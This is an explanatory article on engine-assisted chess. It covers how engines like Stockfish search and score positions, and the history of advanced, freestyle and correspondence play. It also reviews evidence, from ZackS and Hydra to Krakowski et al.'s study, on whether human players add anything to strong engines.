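# Engine-assisted chess and who chooses the moves

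## What does a chess engine decide, and what does it leave to the player?

In engine-assisted chess, a person consults a computer program while deciding what to play. The program, called an engine, searches possible continuations of a position and scores where they lead. Garry Kasparov introduced the practice to the public in June 1998 in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov played a match, each with the engine Fritz 5 running beside him. This format became known as "advanced chess". From 2004, online "freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any help, including several engines and other people. A team of a human and one or more engines came to be called a centaur. Correspondence players, who have days for each move, also use engines openly, and nearly all strong players who compete alone at the board prepare with engines beforehand.

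In each of these settings a person is nominally in charge, but today the engine plays far better than that person. The player may be choosing moves by their own judgment, or may be approving the engine's choice without being able to check it. Which of these is happening depends a good deal on what the engine produces.

### From a position to a score

An engine starts by listing the legal moves. There are 20 in the starting position and often 30 or 40 later. For each move it lists the opponent's replies, then the answers to those, and so on until it reaches some limit. It scores the positions at the end of each line and passes the scores back to the first moves, assuming each side picks its best move.

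Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's replies leave White at +0.80 or −0.30. After B, they leave White at +0.20 or +0.10. Black will choose the lower number each time, so A is worth −0.30 and B is worth +0.10. The engine ranks B first, even though A leads to the highest number. Programmers call this rule minimax. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves a lot of work without changing the result. If the program has already scored B at +0.10, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the reply worth −0.30, because no other reply could raise A's value.

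It doesn't save enough, though. Engines measure depth in plies, or half-moves, and search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine that dominates computer tournaments, estimate that a full search would stall at about depth 8 or 10, even at millions of positions a second. So engines also cut branches that they only guess are bad. They drop moves that look poor, search others less deeply than the stated depth, and search forcing moves, such as checks, more deeply. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply on average, discarding more than 90% of the available moves. As a result, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain search would have found.

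An engine that reports "depth 30" has therefore not necessarily examined every line for 30 plies. *Chess AI* (2021), a comparison of engine designs, notes that the program corrects a wrongly discarded line only once the search is deep enough that the cut no longer applies. Moves past the end of the searched lines affect the score only through the estimate the engine makes at the end of each line.

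Engines have often misjudged fortresses, which are positions that the side with less material can hold forever because the other side has no way in. An engine that counts an extra rook and finds no forced draw within its search horizon may keep reporting a large advantage that will never become a win. Stockfish 18 handles fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, according to its release note.

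Near the end of a game, exact results can replace an engine's estimates. An endgame tablebase stores positions with few pieces left, each with its result under perfect play. Lichess' *Op1* explains that programmers build these tables backwards from checkmate and known wins. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man produced the first free set to cover every position with up to seven pieces, kings included, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal seven-piece positions and nearly a hundred times as many with eight. Full eight-piece tables are not in prospect, but Lichess now offers a subset that covers about half of the eight-piece endings reached in real games. The subset includes an ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move held the draw,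 which anyone can now look up.

### Neural networks and playing strength

Until 2020, people wrote Stockfish's scoring rules by hand. They decided how much an exposed king or a weak pawn should count, and the program added up the terms. Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network that learned to score positions from many examples, and version 16.1 removed the handwritten rules. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine descended from DeepMind's AlphaZero, relies more on its network than Stockfish does. According to *Matilda*, a study of how to predict human moves (Carlson, 2026), Leela's network estimates the chance of winning and also guides the search towards promising moves.

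Replacing handwritten rules with a network made the scores much better but harder to explain. A programmer could look up which handwritten term had decided a score, whereas a network returns only a number. The player still gets the line of play behind that number, but has to work out alone what is good about the position it leads to. Consulting both Stockfish and Leela doesn't provide a fully independent second opinion either, because Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored.

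Stockfish 19 is the current version. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates its release to 5 September 2026. The developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. An Elo rating is a number that predicts results between two players from their past results. If A's rating exceeds B's by $D$ points, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

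so a lead of 44 points predicts about 56%. Stockfish's *General terms* puts the gain from the switch to neural scoring at hundreds of points.

The gap between the engine and the best humans is harder to measure. According to the release note for Stockfish 18, the engine is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. Some rating lists gave version 15.1 more than 4000 points, and the best humans are rated a little above 2800, but those lists are based on games between engines and use a different scale from human ratings. The developers say it is almost impossible to rate Stockfish on the human scale, because a person would first have to draw and win a handful of games against it. Their most concrete comparison dates from 2020, when they estimated that Stockfish 11, on an ordinary four-core machine, would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time,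 or about seven seconds against two hours. In the project's own very fast test games, version 15 was nearly 400 points stronger than version 11, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*.

### Three moves on a screen

Here is an invented but typical display. White is to play after 1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Nf6, a common opening position, and has asked for the three best moves. (N and B stand for knight and bishop, x for a capture and O-O for castling.)

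| Candidate move | Score | Depth | Main line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.Nf3 | +0.31 | 32 | 4.Nf3 Be7 5.Bf4 O-O 6.e3 |
| 4.cxd5 | +0.29 | 32 | 4.cxd5 exd5 5.Bg5 c6 6.e3 |
| 4.Bg5 | +0.28 | 32 | 4.Bg5 Be7 5.e3 O-O 6.Nf3 |

A candidate move is a move worth analyzing before choosing what to play. The score is the engine's evaluation of the position, with a plus sign when White stands better. The main line is the sequence of moves the engine rates as best for both sides.

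In older engines, an evaluation of +0.31 meant an advantage of roughly 31 hundredths of a pawn (31 centipawns). Stockfish now ties the scale to results. A position at +1.00 is one that the engine wins half the time against itself in fast games, and a position at 0.00 is almost certainly a draw. In the forum thread *Interpeting Chess Engine Analysis*, Erhard Henkes replied to Hintze with engine output in which the top move, at +0.23, had a 1.9% chance of a win, 98.0% of a draw and 0.1% of a loss. The next move, at +0.14, had a 1.2% chance of a win. That difference of nine centipawns changed the chance of a win by only 0.7 percentage points, so the two or three centipawns that separate the moves in the table make almost no difference between equal engines.

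One can put this more formally with a measure from *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), a study of positions that engines score as level and in which human results nonetheless lean one way. It turns the scores into shares,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/100}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/100}}$$

where $s_i$ is a move's score in centipawns, and then computes how evenly the shares spread. A position with one good move gives that move most of the total. Applied to the three candidates above, the formula gives 33.9%, 33.2% and 32.9%.

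The engine's ranking of moves may also change if it keeps running. A deeper search may find a reply that lowers the leading move's score, or return to a discarded line and raise another move's score. Some positions settle sooner than others, and *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* measures this by how much the score changes as the search goes from depth 12 to depth 28. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) gives an extreme case from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces in the starting position. At depth 10, one starting position scored +5.89, normally a crushing advantage, but the largest advantages at that depth turned out to be mostly artefacts of shallow search. The list of most lopsided positions still changed between depths 30 and 40.

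An engine can give a different answer even without searching further. When it runs on several processor threads, the order of its work varies, and SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the documentation of a processor benchmark built on Stockfish, warns that users can get a different "best" move from one run to the next.

Asking an engine for alternative moves can weaken its play. In fast test games, Stockfish 15.1 lost about 157 Elo points when it had to compute three lines instead of one in the same time. When both versions searched to the same depth, the one computing three lines was stronger by about 54 points. So the loss comes from the time the extra lines take, and a player with days to spare can mostly make up for it by letting the engine run longer.

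When an engine rates several moves as nearly equal, their order depends partly on the machine and on when somebody stopped the search. A player who always takes the top move in such positions is choosing almost at random, but this usually does no harm. If all three candidates lead to a draw, it hardly matters which one comes first.

### The parts of choosing a move

"Choosing a move" covers several jobs that engines and people can divide between them:

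- setting the aim, such as playing for a win or making sure of a draw;
- proposing candidate moves;
- evaluating them;
- selecting one;
- deciding when to stop analysing.

Psychologists have long divided the process in a similar way. Adriaan de Groot, who studied how masters think, described four phases: orientation, exploration, investigation and proof. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, sorted 84 recent bodies of chess research into a finer scheme of nine stages. These include generating candidates, evaluating them, selecting an action, longer-range planning and "metacognition", which covers judging whether to keep thinking. They found plenty of work on evaluation and selection but much less on planning and metacognition. This gap is a problem for anyone studying centaurs, because setting the aim and deciding when to stop are the jobs that engines most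 clearly leave to the person.

A chess engine is built to look for the move with the highest score against best play. It has no information about whether its user needs a win in the last round or whether the opponent handles endgames badly. In analysis mode, it keeps searching until it reaches a set limit or someone stops it. When two moves keep swapping places at the top of the list, the person who stops the search may choose the move without meaning to.

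The split of work between engine and player depends on the format. The table shows what the rules and equipment allow the player to do, though players may do less in practice.

| Format | Aim | Candidates | Evaluation | Selection | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | person | person and engine | mostly engine | person | person, against the clock |
| Freestyle | person or team | people and engines | mostly engines | person or team, unless they delegate it | person or team, against the clock |
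| Correspondence | person | person and engine | mostly engine | person | person, over days |
| Engine-only | built in | engine | engine | engine | engine |
| Preparation at home | person | person and engine | mostly engine | person | person |
| Unaided play afterwards | person | person, partly from memory | person, partly from memory | person | person |

At León each player had an hour for the whole game, so consulting the engine about one move left less time for the rest. Freestyle entrants could set several engines to work and compare the results, or simply let one engine play unattended. (The name "Freestyle Chess" has since also become attached to Chess960, which is a different thing.)

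Correspondence chess has the slowest clock, and its main governing body, the International Correspondence Chess Federation, requires rated events to allow computers (ICCF 2026). Its rules also set a minimum of 150 days for 50 moves in games on its server, an average of three days a move. Players can make claims based on seven-piece tablebases, so they may not need to play out the end of a game. CCLA's *Rules of play*, from an American correspondence league, separates "Traditional" games, in which players may use books and databases of past games but no engine, from "Advanced" games, in which engines may help select the moves.

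No human intervenes once a game starts in engine-only events such as the Top Chess Engine Championship, which Stockfish has won 19 times (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). People still write the programs and often pick the starting positions. Top engines almost always draw with one another from balanced openings, so testers use openings that give one side a clear advantage.

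Unaided play after engine preparation is the hardest case to place in the table. A 2019 essay in The New Atlantis reports that leading grandmasters may have prepared fifteen or more moves before they sit down. No engine is present during the game and the player can play any move, but an engine may have chosen the first hour's moves the week before.

### Two tests

Two tests help to separate judgment from approval.

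The replacement test is to imagine a different person using the same engine, with the same hardware and time, and consider whether the moves or the result would change. If neither would, the original player made no difference, even if they felt they did. The moves can change without changing the result. For example, three players looking at the display above may each play a different fourth move and all draw.

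The other test, the own-reason test, is whether the player could have rejected the move for a reason of their own. The reason must bear on the move and not just repeat the engine's score, but it need not come from deeper analysis than the engine's. A player might pass over 4.cxd5 because the exchange fixes the central pawns early and this opponent is comfortable with the result, or because they want a less settled position in a last-round game. A player who plays the engine's first choice with no reason of their own for or against it ratifies the move, while one who plays a different move on their own judgment overrides the engine. A player who has good reasons of their own for the engine's first choice agrees with the engine without ratifying the move. By contrast, the amateur spectators described in the New Atlantis essay follow a broadcast with an engine running and so "know" the best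 move, but could not explain the logic behind it.

A player can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. A player who rolls a die to pick among three near-equal candidates changes the moves, and so passes the replacement test as far as moves go, but has no reason for any of them. A grandmaster who recaptures a queen understands why, and would refuse if the recapture allowed checkmate, but fails the replacement test because any other competent player would make the same move. The tests also need different evidence. Results from many players with comparable engines can bear on the replacement test, while the own-reason test depends on how players work and what they can explain when the engine's score is hidden.

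## Did human players make engines stronger in advanced and freestyle chess?

Before the first match at León, Kasparov used a game he had played against Viswanathan Anand the day before to explain what he wanted from a machine. In ChessBase's *The Sunday treat*, he says that with a computer he would have entered one pawn move, 20.g4, checked all the lines and had the full answer within five minutes. He already knew where to look, and the engine would have given him the confidence to play the move. A player who works like this easily passes the own-reason test, because the idea is theirs and the engine only checks it.

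The match itself fits this picture less well. A month before León, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With engines to help them, they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed the change to the machine cancelling his advantage in calculating tactics. He also wrote that human creativity mattered even more with engines, because both players could concentrate on strategy instead of worrying about tactical blunders.

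These two views are hard to reconcile. Kasparov was the best player in the world at both strategy and tactics, so he should still have won the match if strategy had come to decide the games. ChessBase credits Topalov with using Fritz efficiently to defend. Perhaps plans that were good enough to beat an unaided grandmaster were not enough against one with an engine to find the defensive moves. But six games are a very small sample, and Kasparov noted that the players had little time on the clock to consult their engines.

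The format continued at León until 2002. Anand won in 1999, 2000 and 2001, and then lost to Vladimir Kramnik. The players were all elite and had comparable machines, and none of them played an engine running alone. The León matches can therefore suggest that engines narrow the gap between players, but they can't show whether a person improves an engine.

### Augmentation and synergy

Ciancarini and Pareschi give formulas for two claims that people often run together. Let $P(H)$ be the performance of the human alone, $P(A)$ that of the engine alone and $P(H+A)$ that of the two together. Augmentation is the human's gain from having the engine:

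$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

Synergy is the pair's gain over whichever partner is stronger:

$$\Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H), P(A)\}$$

Suppose that in 100 games against the same opponents, a player alone scores 5 points, an engine alone scores 60, and the player with the engine scores 57. Augmentation is 57 − 5 = 52 points. Synergy is 57 − 60 = −3 points, so the engine did better without the player. If the pair had scored 64, synergy would have been +4.

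The invented case with negative synergy is plausible. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did better than the person alone, but it did not outperform the better of the two partners working alone.

Nobody seriously doubts augmentation in chess, but synergy is disputed. Measuring it properly would require the same engine to play with and without the person, on the same hardware and clock. No freestyle event was set up quite that way, but freestyle came much closer than León did because some entrants left their engines to play unattended.

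### ZackS and the better process

Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments on Playchess, a server run by the German company ChessBase. People call them the PAL/CSS events, after the sponsor and the magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*. In the first, 48 entrants played a qualifier, and the top eleven joined grandmasters and computer teams in the main tournament. Each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds a move.

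An unknown entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main tournament with 6.5 out of 8, each by a full point, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). It then won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600.

ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, and said some of their opponents were rated about 1000 points higher. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 points below an opponent should score roughly one point in every 300 games. Some observers suspected that a hidden grandmaster, maybe Kasparov, was supplying the plans. Kasparov denied it.

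Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs and mostly consulted the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each decision they picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience of similar positions or on what the engines agreed on. They then analyzed different lines separately. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, and they considered their knowledge of how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position one of their main strengths.

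Stephen's notes to the third game of the final are a rare record of this in practice. His team had prepared an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of engine games. On move 7 they made the normal bishop retreat, because castling was less common and might have made Dobrov stop and think. Dobrov went straight into the main line, as they had hoped. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game from a few months earlier.

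On move 23, almost every engine rated the quiet pawn move h3 best. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen to e3 instead. They thought that Black's only sensible plan was to advance his center pawns, and that the queen move would force him to misplace his own queen first. They played h3 on the next move. A little further on, Fritz 8 rated Black's position slightly better, but White won.

The queen move was clearly an override, made for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's score, but it is much less clear that the move won the game. Stephen thought Black might already have been lost in practice by move 18, in which case the preparation had mostly decided the game. They also said that very complex positions were their main weakness, since an hour was often too short to resolve them, and that in one earlier game they were "probably even lost" after a bad bishop move.

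Kasparov drew a much-repeated conclusion: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone." He added that this combination had also beaten strong players whose process was worse. This second claim has decent support. ZackS scored 12.5 out of 15 before the knock-out stage, against many people with similar or better engines, so the score is hard to attribute entirely to luck. By the replacement test, the two people in ZackS affected the result.

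The winners were weak at playing chess alone, but they were specialists in openings and in how engines go wrong, so "weak human" understates their skill. Because Kasparov had no separate measure of their process, he was to some extent inferring its quality from their win.

There is less evidence about strong computers playing alone. Kasparov's example was Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer owned by the tournament's sponsor. Hydra had two entries. A 16-processor version called Chimera played unattended and scored 3.5 out of 8, while a 32-processor version called Scylla played with human intervention and scored 4 out of 8. Both missed the quarter-finals. Hydra's team blamed software that was installed two days before the event and not fully tested.

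### Nickel against Hydra

Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster from Berlin, played Hydra Chimera at a much slower pace and won their first two games over about six months. Nickel could also consult engines, so this was another contest between a centaur and a machine. In ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005), he said that Hydra had disregarded principles and got into difficulties for no good reason, once in the middlegame and once in an endgame.

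Chimera calculated about 40 million moves a second and had plenty of time, but Nickel thought that this made no difference in quiet positions. Once the machine had misjudged such a position, he believed, deeper calculation didn't correct the error. This is plausible for a program that scores the position at the end of each line. If it misjudges the kind of position that all its lines lead to, searching further mostly repeats the mistake.

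Nickel also met Hydra in the 2005 freestyle tournament and drew after 102 moves, with Hydra attacking his fortress to no effect. He noticed that commercial engines on strong machines also got into trouble there when they played without human advice. He thought this would probably not have happened in games of 15 minutes or less.

Nickel's own record against engines was mixed, though. In *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence Chess Lives"), he described another correspondence match from the same period, against six engines that played anonymously. The engines led 3.5–1.5 with one game unfinished. Nickel later drew a third game with Hydra, so his score over the eight finished games from the two matches was even.

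### The engines' good years

In the second PAL/CSS tournament, in spring 2006, engines playing alone did better than centaurs. Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in the chess world, left the engine Rybka to play alone on one ordinary PC. It won the main tournament with 7.5 points out of 8, a point and a half ahead of everyone else. Only 24 of the 146 entrants ran their engines unattended throughout, according to Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*, but four of the eight finalists were pure engines. Only two of about thirty titled players reached the final. Hydra, which by then ran on 64 processors and was counted among the engine players, won the title.

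Nickel suspected that the clock was part of the reason. The organizers had cut the time to 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, and players faced four rounds in a row. Someone operating an engine by hand could be playing for up to eight hours without a break. Another 25 entrants switched between centaur and engine play during the tournament, usually because a tired centaur let the engine play alone or because an engine's owner was unhappy with how it was playing.

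Something similar happened in 2007, when a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing on its own, finished first of 112 in the main stage of the sixth event (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the ten-entry final. Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's programmer, and his wife Iweta Rajlich, an international master and opening expert, won the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

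Nickel later explained this pattern by saying that centaurs did better in finals where everyone plays everyone because they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare for them. In a large open event, they learned whom they were playing shortly before the round. If so, much of the human contribution came before the game began. Many centaurs did outperform the best machines alone between 2005 and 2008, but in 2006 an unattended engine on a cheap PC finished ahead of all of them in the main event. The usual summary of the period therefore seems too simple. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), for instance, states that the centaurs of those years outperformed the best machines alone.

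### Regan's comparison

Tournament results are noisy, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to judge the moves directly. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 by computers in the same years. About half of the computer performances came from international competitions and the rest from CEGT, a group that tests engines in long matches. Regan had Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, search every position to depth 19. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, which might have favored the many teams that had played with older versions of Rybka.

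Regan ranked the performances on three measures:

- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice;
- the average error per move, meaning how much worse the move was by Stockfish's evaluation;
- the same error, scaled to allow for the larger mistakes that players make when one side is already ahead.

The two groups were nearly equal in size, so each should fill about half of the top places if they were equally good. On move-matching, freestyle took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both error measures, it took slightly less than half. Regan traced this shortfall to the CEGT matches, which had lower errors than the other computer events. Those matches also allowed more time than freestyle did, with two hours for the first 40 moves.

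The move-matching result is the weaker kind of evidence, despite its apparently large margin, because the measure penalizes a player as much for choosing the second of two equally good moves as for blundering a queen. It may also favor teams that work by consensus. If a centaur consults three engines and plays the move on which they agree, a fourth engine will probably agree too. That would be a real benefit of freestyle methods, but it need not come from human chess judgment.

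Average error is the better measure here, since choosing between near-equal moves barely affects it. More awkwardly, both kinds of measure could count a correct override as a mistake if Stockfish 4 misjudged the same positions as the earlier engines. Freestyle players hoped to add something where those engines were wrong, such as beyond the search horizon. The ZackS queen move would very likely have counted as a mismatch, whether or not it was the best move.

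Regan's figures also cover the whole set of PAL/CSS tournaments, so the "freestyle" group presumably includes entries like Varkey's, in which nobody intervened. Top-100 lists describe only the best performances, so they are compatible with a few excellent teams and many centaurs who made their engines worse. The study gives good reason to think that the best freestyle play was at least comparable with the best computer play of its time, but it can't separate the person's contribution from the effect of extra engines and hardware.

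### Centaurs against engines, 2014 and 2017

The best direct comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 invited players met one another over 29 rounds, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, participants could choose to play as a centaur or leave an engine to play alone. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) counted 96 games between centaurs and engines playing alone in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5–42.5.

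That is 55.7%, or a lead of about 40 Elo points, with a rough 95% interval from about level to a lead of 84 points. The centaurs had White more often, in 54 of the games, and they scored 65% with White and only 44% with Black. Weighting the two colors equally lowers their overall score to 54.4%, or a lead of about 31 points.

Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. Again, much of what the humans contributed seems to have been preparation.

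Some of what looks like human skill may also have come from the centaurs using a better computer, or several computers. In 30 of the 96 games, their opponent was a private engine called Cryptic, whose owners ran it on some of the strongest machines in the event. Cryptic and the centaurs finished level, with four wins each. Against the other engines, the centaurs scored 58%.

One game from the event shows how a person could help an engine or fail to. Erdogan Günes, playing Black as a centaur, had a choice between a rook move that led to an equal endgame and a queen check that kept his attack going. Several engines scored both at or near 0.00, and he trusted them and took the endgame. The check was winning, through a rook sacrifice whose benefit came about ten moves later. In later tests, the engine Houdini 4 took 80 minutes even to rank the check first, and Stockfish needed three minutes to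 find it unaided. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish needed only about half a minute to rate the sacrifice as probably winning.

So a person who only suspected that the attack was worth continuing could have steered the engine to the answer several times faster than it got there alone. Günes didn't do this. During the three and a half minutes he spent thinking, his opponent was watching a different engine and saw how strong the check was.

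*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that a team playing as Intagrand, led by Anson Williams of England, won the event with 20.5 points from 29 games. In the 2017 Ultimate Challenge, held on the same server, an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur third. Late in the tournament, Ozymandias (2017) reported in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* that Zor had 7.5 points from 12 games and the next two players, both centaurs, had 7 from 12. A half-point lead over 12 games is not evidence that Zor was stronger. Ozymandias also warned that the server might have mislabeled which players were centaurs.

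| Event | Unattended engines | Centaurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, main tournament | Hydra Chimera, 3.5/8 | ZackS first, 6.5/8 |
| 2006, main tournament | Rybka first, 7.5/8 | best score 6/8 |
| 2007, main tournament | Mission Control first | all behind it |
| 2007, final | Mission Control sixth of ten | Rajlich team first |
| 2014, after 18 rounds | 42.5/96 against centaurs | 53.5/96 against engines |
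| 2017, late in the event | Zor first, 7.5/12 | next two, 7/12 each |

### When did centaurs lose their edge?

The economist Tyler Cowen, who had helped make centaurs famous as a model for human work alongside machines, thought by November 2013 that their advantage might be ending. His Marginal Revolution post *What are humans still good for?* (2013) listed four things a person could add: cutting off useless lines of analysis, noticing where engines disagree and making them look again, managing the clock, and setting traps in the opponent's prepared openings. All but the second become harder as engines improve. Engines still disagree sometimes, but as they get closer to perfect play, it becomes harder for a person to tell which one to trust.

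Cowen's claim depended on how much time the players had. In games of a minute or less, people had long added nothing to the engine's play. At 90 minutes a game, the best human-engine teams had been ahead of engines alone in about 2008, but some commentators doubted that this was still true in 2013. They thought people still helped at a day per move. The 2014 results were slightly better for human-engine teams than the pessimists might have expected. The 2017 results were consistent with the pessimistic view but did not prove it.

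A centaur can do worse than its engine would alone, even if the person always plays the engine's first choice. Nickel pointed out in 2014 that centaurs lose time operating their programs and sometimes make input errors. An unattended engine analyzes without interruption on the opponent's time and can answer an expected move at once.

Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once the engine is far stronger than the player, the player's interventions are less likely to improve its choices and still likely to make them worse. They think people can then contribute in other ways, such as choosing and configuring the engines. Krakowski and colleagues, whose study they cite, found that ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once strong engines were involved.

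The case that the human advantage has ended therefore rests mostly on how much engines have improved. The argument is strong, because the 2014 engines missed a winning attack that a person could have pointed them towards, and every such gap that programmers close leaves less for the person to do. But it is still an inference. No published event since 2017 has set centaurs against unattended engines of current strength, and the earlier events never gave both sides the same engine and hardware.

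A controlled test would give both sides the same engine, computer and clock, and have them play each opening twice with colors reversed. It would also need far more games than any freestyle tournament provided. If the centaurs were 10 Elo points stronger, they would score about 51.4%. With four games in five ending in draws, it would take nearly a thousand games for that score to be two standard errors above 50%. At the 2014 time control, a 60-move game can last three and a half hours, and a person would have to play the centaur's side in every game.

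## Which human skills mattered once both sides had an engine?

Nobody has run a test of that size. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) instead compared how the same people did with and without engines. If a skill helps people win ordinary games but stops helping once both players have engines, something else must be deciding the centaur games.

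The researchers looked at three formats, which they call conventional, centaur and engine chess. In engine chess the program plays alone, but a person has chosen it, adjusted its settings and prepared its openings. In 2017 they collected the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to then, including the PAL/CSS events and those on InfinityChess, the server that hosted the Freestyle Battle. They identified the players behind the aliases, kept only members of FIDE, the international chess federation, and looked up their ordinary tournament games since 2000. This left 112 players from 39 national federations. The players' ratings averaged a little over 1800, and their engines' ratings averaged 3155.

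### What happened to chess skill

Krakowski and colleagues modeled each game as a win, draw or loss for the player. For wins, the model has the form

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{draw})} = \beta R + \dots$$

where $R$ is the player's Elo rating and the remaining terms cover things like the opponent's rating, the color of the pieces and the player's age. A matching equation covers losses. In conventional games $\beta$ was 0.0048. One standard deviation of Elo in the sample was 183 points, so a player rated that much higher had $e^{0.0048 \times 183} \approx 2.4$ times the odds of winning rather than drawing. Averaged over the sample, this raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. It also cut the chance of losing by about 16 points.

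| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main model | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in plies | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Odds of a win rather than a draw, with 183 more Elo points | × 2.4 | × 1.0 | too uncertain to use |
| Odds of a loss rather than a draw, with 183 more Elo points | × 0.48 | × 0.85 | too uncertain to use |

In centaur games, a higher rating no longer helped people win, but it still helped them a little to avoid losing. The authors call this effect negligible and put it at 0.01%, but that figure appears to be per Elo point, which would make it about 2 percentage points for a 183-point difference. The effect was larger when they added the engine's rating to the model, which reduced the sample to 499 games. A player rated 183 points higher had about 25% lower odds of losing rather than drawing. "Obsolete", their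 word for traditional chess skill in these formats, is therefore too strong for centaur play, since a better player with the same engine seems to have lost somewhat less often.

The engine column is much weaker evidence. If 77% of the 122 games were draws, only about 28 had a winner, and the model had to estimate the effects of rating, age, nationality, year and more from those games. Its best estimate was that an extra 183 Elo points cut the odds of winning to about one forty-fifth, which isn't believable, and the uncertainty was so large that the data fit almost any effect, including none. Bayesian tests favored no material effect, but they can't make up for having so few decisive games. It would be surprising if the person's playing strength mattered much in this format anyway, since the person makes no moves.

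The rise in draws also limits how much any skill can affect results. Clearly bad moves, as judged by Stockfish 10, were about 84% rarer in centaur games than in conventional ones, so strong players had fewer mistakes to exploit.

Differences between engines didn't explain the results either. Krakowski and colleagues found no relation between the outcome and either the engine's rating or which engine an entrant used. The best programs were free or cost around $60, so serious entrants could all have one, and the remaining differences in rating were too small to show up in the results. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a weak engine would have done as well.

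### A record of doing well with engines

The researchers measured skill with engines, which they call "human-machine capabilities", by giving each player two scores, one based on earlier results in centaur tournaments and the other on earlier results in engine tournaments. A player one standard deviation higher on the centaur score was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game, about a third of the effect of Elo in conventional chess. In engine games, players with a higher engine score lost less often but didn't win more often. Neither score predicted results in the other format, so operating a centaur and preparing an engine to play alone may be different skills.

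Using past results to predict later ones isn't a mistake in itself, since Elo ratings do the same, though the authors discuss the concern that it is circular. If earlier centaur results had been pure luck, they would not have predicted later ones, so something about these entrants must have carried over from one event to the next. But the score can't identify what it was, because a centaur's results depend on a computer as well as the player's own ability, while a conventional player's depend on ability alone.

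The controls that Krakowski and colleagues describe don't include hardware, and the computers differed a lot. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, where entrants typically ran two PCs each, Nickel counted about 18 machines with four cores, nine with six, and another 20 with between eight and 24. Someone with a 24-core machine probably still had it at the next tournament, so the model's estimate of their human capability would have included the machine's help.

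The paper does test some other explanations. Adding the number of centaur and engine games each person had played made little difference, so the score doesn't seem to be a stand-in for experience. The paper also replaces the score with the number of different engines a player had used in earlier tournaments, which doesn't depend on results. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. This is probably the paper's best evidence that knowing about engines helped, though people who try many engines may well spend more on computers too.

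The finding for engine games is fragile because it depends on having all 122 games. The researchers also knew the engine's rating for 74 of them, and when they analyzed only those games, the effect was no longer statistically significant, whether or not the model included the rating. They attribute this to the smaller sample, and they are probably right.

### Were good players worse with engines?

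Krakowski and colleagues conclude that skill with engines is unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. In their data, a higher Elo was associated with a lower engine score, although the p-value was 0.06 and there were only 84 games. They found no relation between Elo and the centaur score.

These tests are less relevant than they look, because the model compares each player with the same player at other times. This removes all stable differences between people, so the model can detect whether someone's centaur score changes with their Elo, but not whether a grandmaster makes a better centaur than a club player. Most adults' ratings don't move much in a few years, so there was also little change in Elo to analyze.

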